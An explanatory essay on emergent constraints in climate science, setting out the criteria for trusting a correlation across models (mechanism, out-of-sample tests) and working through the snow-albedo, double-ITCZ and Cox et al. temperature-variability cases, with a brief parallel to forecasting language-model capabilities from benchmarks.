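# Requiring a Mechanism Before Trusting an Emergent Constraint, in Climate Science and for Language Models

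## What an emergent constraint is, and how a correlation across models can mislead

An emergent constraint uses a present-day measurement to narrow a climate projection. Climate models disagree about the future, but if the models with more of some present-day quantity also tend to project more of some future quantity, then measuring the first in the real world gives information about the second. Since the mid-2000s, climate scientists have proposed dozens of these constraints, on clouds, snow, forests, the ocean's uptake of carbon and the total warming to expect from carbon dioxide. Some have held up in newer models, and others have failed. Researchers who review the method broadly agree that there is little reason to trust a correlation across models until someone can explain what produces it.

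### Climate models and why they disagree

A climate model is a computer program that solves the equations of physics for air, ocean, ice and land, step by step, on a three-dimensional grid. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, estimate that the atmosphere of a typical recent model has about four million grid boxes. These boxes are still far too large to resolve a single cloud. For each process smaller than a box, modellers write a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates its effect from quantities the grid does resolve, such as the average humidity of the box. Several formulas are usually defensible, and modelling centres choose different ones.

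Together, those choices make the models' projections differ widely. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2024), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, distinguish three reasons why projections vary: nobody knows future emissions, the climate fluctuates by itself from year to year, and the models differ. To show the size of the third, they compared 34 models' projections for one patch of central Europe, using the same high emissions for every model and smoothing out the year-to-year noise. The projected warming by 2100 ranged from about 3 to about 10 degrees.

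A collection of models run on the same experiment is called an ensemble. An ensemble can also be made up of variants of one model, each with different numbers in its formulas. Most work on emergent constraints uses ensembles from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international effort in which modelling centres run the same climate experiments in successive rounds. The relevant rounds here are CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

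Climate scientists most want to pin down equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global surface warming after carbon dioxide doubles. Williamson and colleagues give a range of 1.5 to 6 degrees Celsius across recent models. Much of the disagreement comes from feedbacks, which are responses to warming, such as changes in cloud or snow, that strengthen or weaken it.

Weather forecasters deal with this kind of disagreement by comparing each model's hurricane forecasts with what happened over many storms and keeping the formulas that do better. Climate scientists can't repeat such a test, and people need their projections before the future climate arrives. They can instead grade models on how well they reproduce the present climate. Hall, Cox and colleagues, in *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, repeat the criticism that this practice is like a beauty contest,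 because a model can reproduce average temperature and rainfall well without anybody knowing whether those features matter for its response to greenhouse gases. An emergent constraint is an attempt to find the features that do matter for that response.

### From a correlation to a narrower projection

The procedure begins with two quantities that every model in the ensemble can supply. One is the predictor, X, which scientists can also observe in the real world. The other is the predictand, Y, which lies in the future and exists only in simulations. Each model gives one point on a graph of Y against X. If the points fall near a line or curve, the researcher fits

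Y = f(X) + ε,

where f is the fitted relation and ε is the amount by which each model misses it. This correlation across models is the emergent relationship. The word "emergent" refers to the fact that one model gives only one point, so the relation appears only across the ensemble. It becomes an emergent constraint when the researcher puts in the measured value of X and reads off Y.

For a straight line, Y = a + bX + ε, the new central estimate of Y is a + bX_obs, where X_obs is the measured value of X. Its variance is roughly b²σ²_obs + σ²_ε, where the first term comes from the measurement error, scaled by the slope of the line, and the second from the scatter of the models around the line. A full treatment adds the uncertainty of the line itself, which can be large when there are few models. The scatter depends on the correlation r, and even a perfect measurement leaves a fraction √(1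 − r²) of the original standard deviation of Y. A correlation of 0.7 therefore leaves 71% of the spread. A useful constraint needs a much stronger correlation, a measurement error that is small compared with the differences between models, and preferably a measured value within the models' range, to avoid extrapolation.

An emergent constraint also depends, more than on anything else, on the assumption that a line fitted to models applies to the Earth. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021), in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, call this exchangeability: the relation is supposed to be as likely to hold for the real world as for another member of the ensemble. The graph cannot show that the relation holds for the real world.

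### The snow example

The earliest well-established case concerns snow. Snow has a high albedo, meaning that it reflects much of the sunlight that reaches it. In the snow-albedo feedback, warming melts snow, and the darker ground beneath absorbs more sunlight and warms the air further. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, started from the observation that the same thing happens every spring, when the retreat of northern snow amplifies the seasonal warming. Satellites can therefore measure the feedback year after year.

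Hall and Qu first looked for where the models disagreed. They wrote the strength of the feedback as the product of the incoming sunlight and two other terms. The first is how much the planet's albedo changes when the ground's albedo changes, once the atmosphere's effects are included. Most models agreed on this term to within 10%, with the planet's albedo changing by about half as much as the ground's. The second is how much the ground's albedo changes per degree of warming, and here the 17 models differed by a factor of three. So Hall and Qu based both X and Y on the second term.

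Hall and Qu's predictor is the change in albedo from April to May over land north of 30°N, divided by the change in temperature between those months, in simulations of the twentieth century. Their predictand is the change in April albedo over the same land between the twentieth and twenty-second centuries, again divided by the change in temperature. Across the 17 models, the two correlated with r² = 0.92, which by the arithmetic above would let a perfect measurement cut the spread to about 28% of its original size. The slope was close to one, so a model that loses a given amount of albedo per degree of spring warming also loses about that amount per degree of long-term warming. Hall and Qu's explanation was that snow adjusts to temperature so quickly that it responds in much the same way to warming over a month and over a century. Later work checked this against the models' output.

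To measure the feedback in the real spring, Hall and Qu used nearly twenty years of satellite albedo and temperatures from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a forecasting model. Three models were very close to the observed range. The feedback was too weak in eleven others and too strong in three. The satellites recorded albedo at a single visible wavelength, and converting it to all wavelengths introduces an error that Hall and Qu could not quantify. They argued that this error was unlikely to explain every model's mismatch, because the weakest models could be right only if the satellites exaggerated the April-to-May drop in albedo by a factor of two. That argument seems fair for the weakest models but less decisive for those just outside the range.

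Williamson and colleagues plot the relation for CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 and find that it is strong and linear in all three. It helps that the target is a single feedback over northern land and that both axes show the same physical process. ECS depends on many processes, and constraints on it have a much worse record.

### How the correlation can mislead

The simplest danger is that a correlation arises by chance. On average, one in twenty pairs of unrelated quantities will pass a test at the 95% level. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017) point out in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* that if a researcher tries five predictors unrelated to the predictand, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Climate models offer far more than five candidates. Williamson and colleagues made a toy ensemble in which every "model" was a random number generator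 with 100 outputs, which gives 4,950 pairs to correlate. With only five such models, about 250 of the pairs should show a correlation stronger than 0.88 by chance. With thirty models, the same share of pairs would exceed only 0.36. Real ensembles have a few dozen members at most. In *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) correlated 41,741 present-day quantities from real model output with ECS across 28 CMIP5 models. They found many strong correlations, but chance could account for all of them.

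Smaller searches can mislead too. Many groups try a few predictors each, and those that find a strong correlation publish it, while the failures go unpublished. A reader then can't tell how many attempts preceded a published correlation. In 2012 Fasullo and Trenberth looked through maps of tropical humidity in CMIP3 for the regions that correlated best with ECS, and picked two. When Caldwell and colleagues computed the same two predictors in CMIP5, the correlations were very weak, and they judged the regions almost certainly spurious. In the snow case, by contrast, Hall and Qu started with a physical analogy and used it to choose which two quantities to compare. Caldwell and colleagues argue in the 2014 paper that an ordinary significance test is good enough when the explanation prompted the test, but much less informative when the explanation came afterwards.

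A second danger is that the models are not independent. Modelling centres borrow components from each other, and some submit several versions of one model. Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, trace the CMIP models to 12 main families and report that members of a family often have similar climate properties. Two closely related models appear as two points on the graph but may provide little more evidence than one. Accounting for this changed the result of the 2014 search. Caldwell and colleagues first treated all 28 models as independent and found more strong correlations with ECS than chance would explain. Then they removed the eight most closely related models and replaced them with copies of models from the remaining twenty. The copies added no information and did not change the number of strong correlations, but they made the ensemble look bigger, which made chance seem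 a less likely explanation. With the ensemble counted as roughly 24 independent models, the excess over chance disappeared. Shared code also makes a new round of CMIP a weaker check, since the new models inherit a good deal of code from the old.

The third danger is that something with no counterpart in nature can affect both X and Y in the models, even when the correlation is real and the models are numerous. One such influence is tuning, the adjustment of uncertain parameters until a model matches chosen observations. In CMIP3, models with a certain energy balance over the southern hemisphere tended to have a high ECS, which Trenberth and Fasullo explained in 2010 by the clouds of the Southern Ocean. The correlation almost disappeared in CMIP5. According to Caldwell and colleagues, later work traced much of the original correlation to subtropical clouds instead, and the link between the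 two cloud regions appears to be a product of tuning. A modeller whose clouds are too bright in one place could correct the global total by making them too dim in another. The real atmosphere isn't tuned, so a correlation that arises this way gives no reason to expect the Earth to follow it.

A simplification that all the models share can do the same damage. Sanderson and colleagues demonstrate this with two very small climate models. The first treats the ocean as one layer of water:

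C dT/dt = F − λT,

where T is the warming, C the heat capacity, F the extra heating from greenhouse gases and λ the rate at which the planet sheds heat per degree of warming. The second adds a deep ocean that slowly draws heat from the surface layer. They ran 50 versions of each, with heating that rose for 140 years and then held steady for another 140, and asked whether the warming at year 70 predicts the warming at year 280. With one layer it does, very well, because λ controls both. With two layers the relation is weak, because the deep ocean goes on adjusting long after the heating has levelled off, and the first 70 years do not reveal by how much.

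Someone who had only the one-layer ensemble would see a tight line and could explain it correctly from the equation. But the line is tight because the models leave out the deep ocean, so the prediction for a planet that has one would be precise and wrong.

Real climate models do have deep oceans, but the example shows what can go wrong when every model in an ensemble simplifies a process in the same way. Sanderson and colleagues suspect that the release of carbon from soil is one such process. Many CMIP models use similar formulas for how fast warmer soil releases carbon, so a constraint on future carbon loss from tropical land may only calibrate that formula. Hall and colleagues accept that an emergent constraint cannot detect a bias that every model shares. Stating the mechanism doesn't remove the bias, but critics can then see which formula to compare with real soil. This is largely why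 the published criteria for trusting a constraint put the mechanism first.

Forecasts of what language models can do often have the same form. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. From scores on several benchmarks, researchers infer latent capabilities, which are abilities that nobody observes directly. To make a forecast, a researcher fits a relation across many existing models between their benchmark scores (X) and their performance on some other task (Y), then uses it to predict Y for a model whose scores are known. Observational scaling laws are one version of this method. The existing models serve as the ensemble, and the dangers are familiar. Researchers can try many benchmarks, many models descend from a common ancestor,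 and training on material that resembles the test questions can raise X and Y together without improving the ability that the scores are supposed to reflect.

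## The criteria climate scientists have published

In 2015 Stephen Klein and Alex Hall reviewed the emergent constraints proposed for cloud feedbacks and set out criteria for judging them. Four years later they published a broader framework with Peter Cox and Chris Huntingford, in the paper by Hall and colleagues that repeats the beauty-contest criticism. Both papers put the mechanism first. The mechanism is the chain of causes by which differences between models produce matching differences in X and Y. The papers differ on how to treat a correlation that nobody can explain yet. Caldwell and colleagues, including Klein, found one of the 2015 criteria nearly impossible to apply.

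### Potential, promising and confirmed constraints

Klein and Hall call a relation between X and Y a potential emergent constraint if only statistics support it. It becomes promising once someone suggests a specific physical reason for it, and confirmed once there is evidence that the reason is credible. They classed the snow-albedo relation as confirmed, three of the cloud constraints as promising, and the other cloud constraints as potential.

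Later analysis of how the models treat snow justified the snow relation's status. Models with brighter snow-covered ground have more albedo to lose when the snow melts, so they respond more strongly to warming, both in spring and over a century. The differences between models also come from nearly the same places on both timescales, so a model can't be reaching a realistic average through opposite errors in different regions.

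Klein and Hall regard a strong physical basis as by far the most important criterion. They require an explanation of how differences in the way the models are built affect both X and Y, ideally one that identifies a particular parameter or parameterization. The explanation should account for the size of the differences as well as their direction. It also has to show why a relation seen over days, seasons or years should hold over a century.

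For low clouds over the subtropical oceans, for example, X is how much cloud cover changes from year to year for each degree of change in sea surface temperature, and Y is the change in cloud cover over the twenty-first century. Some models compute low cloud cover from the stability of the lower atmosphere alone. That formula probably makes the clouds respond too little to the sea temperature itself, which makes both X and Y too weak. Low clouds form and dissipate within hours, so they adjust to a warm year well before it ends, and the same sensitivity can plausibly apply to a warm century. Klein and Hall still rated this constraint only promising, because it was unclear why a warmer sea should reduce the clouds when the stability stays the same.

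A clear explanation lets a reader ask whether a model that matches the observed X does so for the right reason or because two large errors cancel. But an explanation starts out as a hypothesis, and Klein and Hall want researchers to show that the proposed mechanism operates in the models. They can do this by analysing the models' output in detail or, more convincingly, by altering the relevant part of a model and running it again. In 2015 the public archives often lacked the output needed for detailed analysis.

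### When the explanation is incomplete

When researchers have only partly explained a correlation, Klein and Hall also consider whether it reappears in other ensembles. A correlation that appears in both CMIP3 and CMIP5 probably has a physical basis. They are suspicious of one that appears among variants of a single model but not across CMIP, where the models differ much more in structure. The reverse is less damaging, because a real correlation across CMIP can be missing from one model's variants if the parameters researchers varied have little effect on the relevant process. Researchers still have to show that this is the reason.

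Klein and Hall also prefer an X and a Y without obvious multiple influences, and for this reason they advise against constraining ECS directly. The one-layer ocean model described earlier helps to show the problem. It stops warming when λT equals F, so

ECS = F/λ,

where F is now the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide. But λ is a sum of contributions from clouds, snow, water vapour and other things. Suppose that a model's low clouds amplify warming too much and its high clouds amplify it too little, by the same amount. The errors cancel in λ, and the model's ECS comes out right. A researcher with a constraint on ECS might then declare this model realistic when two of its feedbacks are wrong.

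One of the promising constraints already had a related difficulty. In 2014 Steven Sherwood and colleagues found that models with more mixing between the lowest layer of tropical air and the air just above it tend to have higher ECS. They argued that the mixing dries the layer where low clouds form, and that warming will speed up the drying because the lowest layer will hold more water vapour to carry away. If so, the mixing should predict the change in low clouds better than it predicts ECS, which has many other causes. They found the opposite, which Klein and Hall called troubling.

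Klein and Hall prefer to collect many narrow constraints, each on a single process. But each constraint alone does little to narrow the range of ECS. Even if every model agreed on the snow-albedo feedback, for example, that range would shrink only slightly.

### Degrees of confirmation

Hall and colleagues use only two categories, proposed and confirmed, but treat confirmation as a matter of degree. They doubt that anyone can ever confirm a constraint completely. A proposed constraint has strong statistical support but no strong explanation, and sometimes not even an intuitive reason to expect a link between X and Y. It moves closer to confirmation as evidence for a mechanism builds up. They name three indicators of progress, which are a plausible mechanism, a verified mechanism and success in an out-of-sample test, which checks the relation in models not used to find it.

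Experts have to judge whether a mechanism is plausible, and plausible mechanisms are fairly easy to find. Hall and colleagues give the example of clouds outside the tropics, which become brighter with warming in all the CMIP5 models. Models with a strong effect in the present climate also tend to have a strong effect under long-term warming. The main mechanism Hall and colleagues cite is that ice particles turn into liquid droplets, which are typically smaller and fall out less readily. Klein and Hall had discussed essentially the same relation in 2015, but they led with a different mechanism, that cold clouds hold more liquid water as they warm, and mentioned the change from ice to liquid only as another possible factor. Both mechanisms are physically sensible, and the correlation can't show how much each contributes.

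To verify a mechanism, researchers have to show that it operates in the models. They can trace through the output how a difference in X leads to a difference in Y, as they did for snow, or they can derive the relation from theory, perhaps by solving a simplified set of equations exactly. Hall and colleagues expect this to be easiest when X and Y involve the same feedback on two timescales. It gets harder as more processes affect either quantity, and they give ECS as an example. Still, they say they don't want to discourage constraints on ECS, whereas Klein and Hall had called the search for such constraints inappropriate.

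An out-of-sample test can be done without explaining why the relation exists. If a relation found in CMIP5 also holds in CMIP6, chance becomes a less likely explanation, much as if the original ensemble had included more models. Hall and colleagues call this indirect evidence of some mechanism. It is indirect because the test doesn't identify the cause, which could still be tuning or a simplification that both generations of models share.

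Hall and colleagues treat a failed test as a strong sign that the constraint can't be confirmed and so can't be used to narrow a projection. The community should discard a relation if researchers show that it arose by chance. A constraint goes back to the proposed category if the work that confirmed it turns out to be flawed.

A sound constraint could also fail if modellers learned of it and corrected X in their models, because that would remove the differences that produced the correlation. Or it could fail if the relevant process existed in only one of the two ensembles. Caldwell and colleagues considered both possibilities for 19 constraints on ECS and found it hard to imagine how either could apply to any of them. Modellers also don't seem to make such corrections quickly. Hall and Qu published the snow constraint in 2006, but the models' spread in that feedback did not narrow in CMIP5.

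### One influence or one dominant influence

Caldwell and colleagues call the rule against multiple influences "probably unworkable". They split each constraint's correlation with ECS into contributions from separate feedbacks, and found that the feedbacks are themselves correlated across models. For almost every constraint, the lapse-rate feedback, which depends on how warming varies with height, opposed the contribution from clouds. A predictor that correlates with one feedback will therefore tend to correlate with others, whether or not it has any physical link to them, so no predictor of ECS could strictly satisfy the rule.

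They ask instead for one dominant source, meaning that the largest contribution to the correlation should be at least twice the size of any other unless there is a good physical reason to expect otherwise. They reason that a physical explanation could easily involve one feedback, or at most two, but is hard to imagine for a complicated mixture.

The factor of two is only a rule of thumb. The argument also applies to ECS in particular, and a constraint on a single feedback would largely avoid the problem, so the finding could equally support Klein and Hall's advice to leave ECS alone. Caldwell and colleagues agree that constraints on single feedbacks are easier to explain. They defend work on ECS because success there would reduce uncertainty the most, while a well-explained constraint on a minor feedback may have little practical use. For instance, they tried the cloud-brightness constraint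 and left it out of their study because it correlated poorly with ECS.

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, offer a way to reconcile the two positions. They tested 11 published constraints on ECS in CMIP6 and found that nearly all had weakened, many of them substantially. They concluded that a constraint needs a mechanism that others can verify independently, and suggested that a constraint on ECS that works through one process is better understood as a constraint on that process. This seems right, because it lets researchers use a correlation with ECS as a clue while claiming only what the mechanism supports.

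Climate scientists also disagree about what to do when two constraints imply different values of ECS. Hall and colleagues take the contradiction as a sign that neither is confirmed, and would reformulate both as constraints on the feedbacks behind them. Caldwell and colleagues think both could be valid, because each may capture a different contribution to ECS. Either way, the next step is to find out which feedback each predictor follows.

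### Publishing a correlation that nobody can explain

Klein and Hall write that a relation should not be called an "emergent constraint" unless it comes with a plausible physical explanation. They aren't entirely consistent about this, since they call their lowest category "potential emergent constraints". Hall and colleagues use the name more freely and think it would be wrong to discourage researchers from publishing unexplained relations. Publication gives others a reason to look for the mechanism, and a complicated relation may take many years to explain.

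Hall and colleagues also complain that people combine unconfirmed relations with observations and assume the result is a real constraint. Early publication makes this more likely, because a value for ECS is easier to repeat than the warning that nobody knows why the method should work. Publishing early seems sensible if the warning is always repeated with the number and researchers also publish their failed searches.

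Their example of a proposed constraint concerns tropical rainfall. The intertropical convergence zone (ITCZ) is the band of heavy rain near the equator where the trade winds meet. Many climate models produce a spurious second band south of the equator in the Pacific, an error called the double ITCZ. *Spread of model climate sensitivity linked to double-Intertropical Convergence Zone bias* (Tian, 2015) compared this error with ECS in 44 models from CMIP3 and CMIP5. Models with a weak double ITCZ had an ECS of about 4.1 degrees, and those with a strong one had an ECS of about 2.2 degrees. At the observed rainfall, where the error is zero, the relation gave an ECS of about 4.0 degrees.

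Tian argued that the rainfall error could physically affect both the cloud and the water-vapour feedbacks. But Hall and colleagues point out that several processes shape both the ITCZ and ECS, with no obvious connection between the two, and Caldwell and colleagues write that the relation "lacks a solid explanation". Caldwell and colleagues describe one possible link through Southern Ocean clouds, but it depends on Trenberth and Fasullo's southern-hemisphere constraint, which had almost disappeared in CMIP5.

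Publication prompted a search for the mechanism. In one proposed mechanism, deep rain clouds spread too far into the subtropics in models with a strong double ITCZ, leaving less room for low clouds in the present climate. A model with fewer low clouds then has a weaker cloud feedback and a lower ECS. Climate modellers tested this by altering the rain band in one model of an idealized planet covered in water, and the clouds and the feedback changed as predicted. They then looked for the same links across 12 models, mostly from CMIP5. Models with more rain in the southeast Pacific had weaker low clouds off Peru, but neither the rain nor the present-day clouds had a statistically significant relation to how those clouds responded to warming. The mechanism was plausible and worked in one model, but it could not explain the correlation across models.

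CMIP6 then provided an out-of-sample test. In the CMIP5 models, Schlund and colleagues found an r² of 0.33 between the rainfall error and ECS. If there were no real relation, a correlation that strong would have a probability of only 0.0013, although even a perfect rainfall measurement would leave 82% of the spread in ECS. The relation vanished in CMIP6, where r² was below 0.01 and the probability was 0.82. The central estimate of ECS barely changed, from 3.87 to 3.84 degrees, but this doesn't support the constraint, because a nearly flat fitted line gives roughly the models' average ECS whatever the observed rainfall.

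The relation may have vanished because it was a coincidence from the start, or because changes in how CMIP6 models represent clouds broke a real link. Researchers can't easily tell which without a verified mechanism, because they don't know which process to check for changes in the newer models.

Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models*, worked in the opposite order, starting with the explanation. If greenhouse gases drive the warming in both the recent past and the future, stronger feedbacks should mean more warming in both. They used this reasoning to choose which years to study. Over the period since 1850, a model with strong feedbacks can still match the observed warming if it also has strong cooling from aerosols (fine particles in the air, many from pollution). After about 1980 the global cooling from aerosols changed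 very little, so they used the warming trend from 1981 to 2017. Across CMIP6 models this trend had a correlation of 0.82 with the transient climate response, the warming after carbon dioxide has risen by 1% a year for 70 years. The correlation with ECS was weaker. They attributed this partly to the ocean's uptake of heat, which affects the transient response and makes its relation to ECS nonlinear, and partly to uncertainty about how the feedbacks will change in future. They declined to give a formal range for ECS.

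### A checklist for a new proposal

A reader who comes across a new emergent constraint could ask these questions:

1. What exactly are X and Y, and does each depend mainly on one process? If Y is ECS, which feedback is X supposed to follow?
2. Which feature of the models' construction makes them differ, and why does it move X and Y together? It isn't enough that both involve clouds. If nobody can answer this, good results on the other questions show at most that the correlation is unlikely to be chance.
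3. Why should a relation on the timescale of X hold on the timescale of Y?
4. Did the explanation come before the correlation, and how many other predictors did the researchers try?
5. Has anyone shown, by analysis, theory or experiment, that the mechanism operates in the models? Until then it is only plausible.
6. Does most of the correlation come from the process in the explanation? Caldwell and colleagues would want its contribution to be at least twice the next largest.
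7. Does the relation hold in models that played no part in finding it? If not, did the newer models change the relevant process?
8. Could a model match the observed X through errors that cancel?
9. Is the uncertainty in the measurement of X small compared with the differences between models?

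## Deriving the expected relation from a simple model

A mechanism stated in words usually implies only that X and Y should rise together. With an equation, researchers can also work out, before looking at the ensemble, whether the relation should be a straight line, how steep it should be, and what else has to stay the same from one model to the next. If the relation later fails, they have a list of assumptions to check.

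The snow-albedo constraint is a short example. In their review, Williamson and colleagues solve an equation for something that takes a time τ to adjust to its surroundings while those surroundings go through a regular cycle. For a yearly cycle, with τ in years, the result is

long-term response = seasonal response × √(1 + (2πτ)²),

where both responses are per degree of temperature change. If snow adjusts within about a week, τ is 0.02 and the square root is 1.01. The two responses should then be almost equal, and Hall and Qu did find a slope close to one. For something that takes ten years to adjust, the square root is about 63, so its seasonal cycle would reveal only a small fraction of its long-term response.

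### From temperature fluctuations to climate sensitivity

Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, used the same approach for ECS. Their predictor is based on how much the global temperature fluctuates from year to year. The mechanism is that a planet which sheds little extra heat when it warms drifts further from its average temperature and returns more slowly. For the same reason, it warms more when carbon dioxide doubles.

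To turn this into an equation, they started from the one-layer ocean model described earlier and replaced the steady heating with random heating:

C dT/dt = −λT + Q(t).

T is now the departure of the global temperature from its average. C is still the heat capacity, and λ is still the heat shed per degree of warming. Q(t) is the random heating and cooling that weather produces. Cox and colleagues treat it as white noise, which means its value at one moment doesn't help predict its value at the next. σ_Q, the standard deviation of Q's yearly average, measures its strength. This is the Hasselmann model, which Klaus Hasselmann proposed in 1976.

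The first step is to find the variance of the temperature, σ_T². Each year the noise adds σ_Q²/C² to the variance, while the loss of heat removes 2(λ/C)σ_T². In the long run the two balance, so

σ_T² = σ_Q² / (2λC).

The second step is to find α, the correlation between the temperature in one year and the next. The noise averages out to zero, so on average a warm or cold anomaly shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ/C) in a year. Therefore

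α = e^(−λ/C), or −ln α = λ/C.

Neither σ_T nor α is enough alone. Small fluctuations could mean that the planet sheds heat readily, or just that it has a large heat capacity. But dividing the variance by −ln α makes C cancel and leaves σ_Q²/(2λ²). The square root of this is the predictor, which Cox and colleagues call Ψ (psi):

Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α) = σ_Q / (√2 λ).

Finally, ECS equals Q_2x/λ, where Q_2x is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Substituting for λ gives

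ECS = √2 (Q_2x / σ_Q) Ψ.

Suppose the temperature has a standard deviation of 0.1 K and a one-year correlation of 0.5. The square root of −ln 0.5 is 0.83, and dividing 0.1 K by 0.83 gives a Ψ of about 0.12 K. If the correlation were 0.7, Ψ would be about 0.17 K, because fluctuations of the same size would fade more slowly.

This formula is a case of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result from statistical physics. By this theorem, you can learn how a system will respond to a small, steady push by watching how it fluctuates when left alone, because the same processes restore it in both cases. For example, a flexible branch sways a lot in gusts of wind and also bends a lot under a load of snow. The theorem strictly applies only to small pushes on systems that are close to equilibrium and respond in proportion to the push. Physicists have used it to understand the jittering of small particles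 in water and the electrical noise in circuits, and Cecil Leith proposed applying it to the climate in 1975. In principle, we could use it to find the Earth's sensitivity without climate models, but we would need a much longer temperature record than we have, from a time when the climate wasn't changing.

### The ratio that has to stay the same

Temperature records give Ψ but not the ratio Q_2x/σ_Q. Nobody can directly observe the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, and Cox and colleagues considered the satellite records of the planet's energy balance too short to give σ_Q. They therefore used the models to supply the ratio. This requires the ratio to be nearly the same in every model, or at least unrelated to ECS.

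This assumption is easy to miss on a graph of ECS against Ψ. Suppose two models have the same Ψ and the same Q_2x, but σ_Q is 25% larger in the second. The formula gives the second model a 20% lower ECS, since 1/1.25 is 0.8. The second model's weather disturbs the temperature more, so the model must restore the temperature more strongly to have the same Ψ.

If σ_Q varies at random between models, the points scatter around the line and the constraint gets weaker. A σ_Q that varies systematically with ECS is worse. The formula can be rearranged as

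Ψ = ECS × σ_Q / (√2 Q_2x),

so if the more sensitive models also have weaker noise, the two effects oppose each other and Ψ may hardly differ between models.

Cox and colleagues checked the assumption by using the variability of the energy flow at the top of each model's atmosphere as a stand-in for σ_Q. Across their CMIP5 models the ratio had almost no correlation with ECS (r = −0.02). It averaged about 8.7, from which they predicted a slope of 12.2 for ECS plotted against Ψ.

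### The published estimate

Cox and colleagues used 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre. They took each model's simulated annual global temperature from 1880 to 2016 and removed a straight-line trend within a moving 55-year window, which was supposed to leave only the random fluctuations. They then calculated Ψ in each window and averaged the results. Models with a larger Ψ tended to have a higher ECS, with a correlation of 0.77 and a gradient of 12.1.

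They used the observed temperature record to estimate an ECS of 2.8 degrees, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 and a 95% range of 1.6 to 4.0. They put the probability of an ECS above 4.5 degrees at less than 1%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, so the new 66% range was 60% narrower.

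That comparison makes the relation look stronger than it is. By the arithmetic given earlier, a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 64% of the models' spread even if the measurement is perfect. The rest of the apparent improvement comes from the IPCC range being wider than the spread of these 16 models.

The match between the two gradients also calls for some caution. Cox and colleagues tried a range of window widths and chose 55 years, which gave the smallest uncertainty in ECS. They then reported that the gradient at this width was very close to the predicted one. They suggest that a window that separates the trend from the fluctuations well should give both results. That is reasonable, but the match would be stronger evidence if they had fixed the width in advance.

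### Objections to the derivation

*Nature* published three comments on the paper in 2018, alongside a reply. The critics' main objection was that past temperatures reflect more than random weather. Volcanic eruptions, greenhouse gases and aerosols also changed the temperature, and subtracting a straight line doesn't remove all of their effects. Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira made this point in *Assumptions for emergent constraints* (2018) and found that removing these effects with better methods slightly weakened the relation.

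Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018), in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, tested the theory with control runs, which are simulations with no changes in greenhouse gases, volcanoes or the sun. The correlation between Ψ and ECS was still strong, at 0.80, which supports the basic theory. But Ψ varied less between models, and the line relating ECS to Ψ was steeper. When they put the observed Ψ into this relation, the central estimate of ECS rose to 4.0 degrees, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 5.4.

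I would not treat that higher range as a better estimate, because the observed Ψ includes the effects of volcanoes and greenhouse gases while the control runs do not.

But it does show that the answer depends heavily on how much of the forced change is left in X. They also sampled the control runs in 137-year pieces, the length of the observed record. Only about 7% of these samples gave a correlation as strong as the original 0.77, so about a century of purely random fluctuations is usually too short to show the relation that clearly.

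In *Cox et al. reply*, Cox, Williamson and colleagues (2018) accepted that some of the forced change remains, but argued that it helps because, under the same forcing, more sensitive models react more strongly, which also gives them a larger Ψ. They demonstrated this effect with collections of simple models tuned to imitate CMIP5.

This is a good defence of the correlation, but it changes the mechanism. Ψ then partly measures how strongly a model responds to volcanoes and greenhouse gases, and the white-noise equation doesn't give the gradient for that part. The argument also works only if the models receive nearly the same forcing, but their aerosol cooling differs, which is why Tokarska and colleagues restricted their own constraint to the years after 1980.

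Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues made a related objection in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity* (2018). In the preprint of that comment, *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*, they repeated the analysis with temperatures from 1880 to 1975 only, leaving out the decades with the strongest warming. The constraint then had almost no effect, giving an estimate of 3.2 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.7, compared with 3.3 and 0.7 from the models without it. The central estimate also changed with the length of the window. It was 3.4 degrees with a 5-year window, 2.5 with a 25-year window and 2.9 with a 75-year window.

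A physical argument supports a window of intermediate width. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, point out that the models adjust to heating on two timescales, about 4 years and about 200 years. A 55-year window falls between them, so it removes the slow adjustment and keeps the fast one. But a 25-year window also falls between them, and it gives a noticeably lower ECS.

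Rypdal and colleagues also noticed that the fitted line contains a constant that is missing from the theoretical formula, which gives an ECS of zero when Ψ is zero. The observed Ψ is about 0.13 K, which at a gradient of 12.1 contributes only 1.6 degrees to the published estimate. The remaining 1.2 degrees must come from the constant, which nobody had derived. This seems to be one of the more serious objections, because a large part of the estimate is unexplained even if the theory accounts for the slope.

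### Whether one layer is enough

Other critics thought the one-layer model was too simple because it leaves out the deep ocean, which mattered so much in Sanderson and colleagues' example.

Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018), in *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, therefore solved the equations for two more realistic models. The first has a surface layer and a deep ocean, and its solution is approximately

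ECS = √2 Q_2x Ψ / (σ_Q a_f),

where a_f is the share of the response to heating that happens on the fast timescale. That share is about 3/5 on average and varies by only about 13% between CMIP5 models, so the relation remains close to a straight line. It survives here because yearly fluctuations depend mostly on the fast adjustment. In Sanderson and colleagues' example, the aim was to predict warming centuries ahead, while the deep ocean was still catching up.

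In the second model, heat spreads gradually down through a continuous ocean. Ψ and ECS are no longer strictly proportional, but their relation is nearly linear over the range of values that fits CMIP5. This model also comes closest to matching how the size of real temperature fluctuations depends on how long they last; neither of the layered models matches this well.

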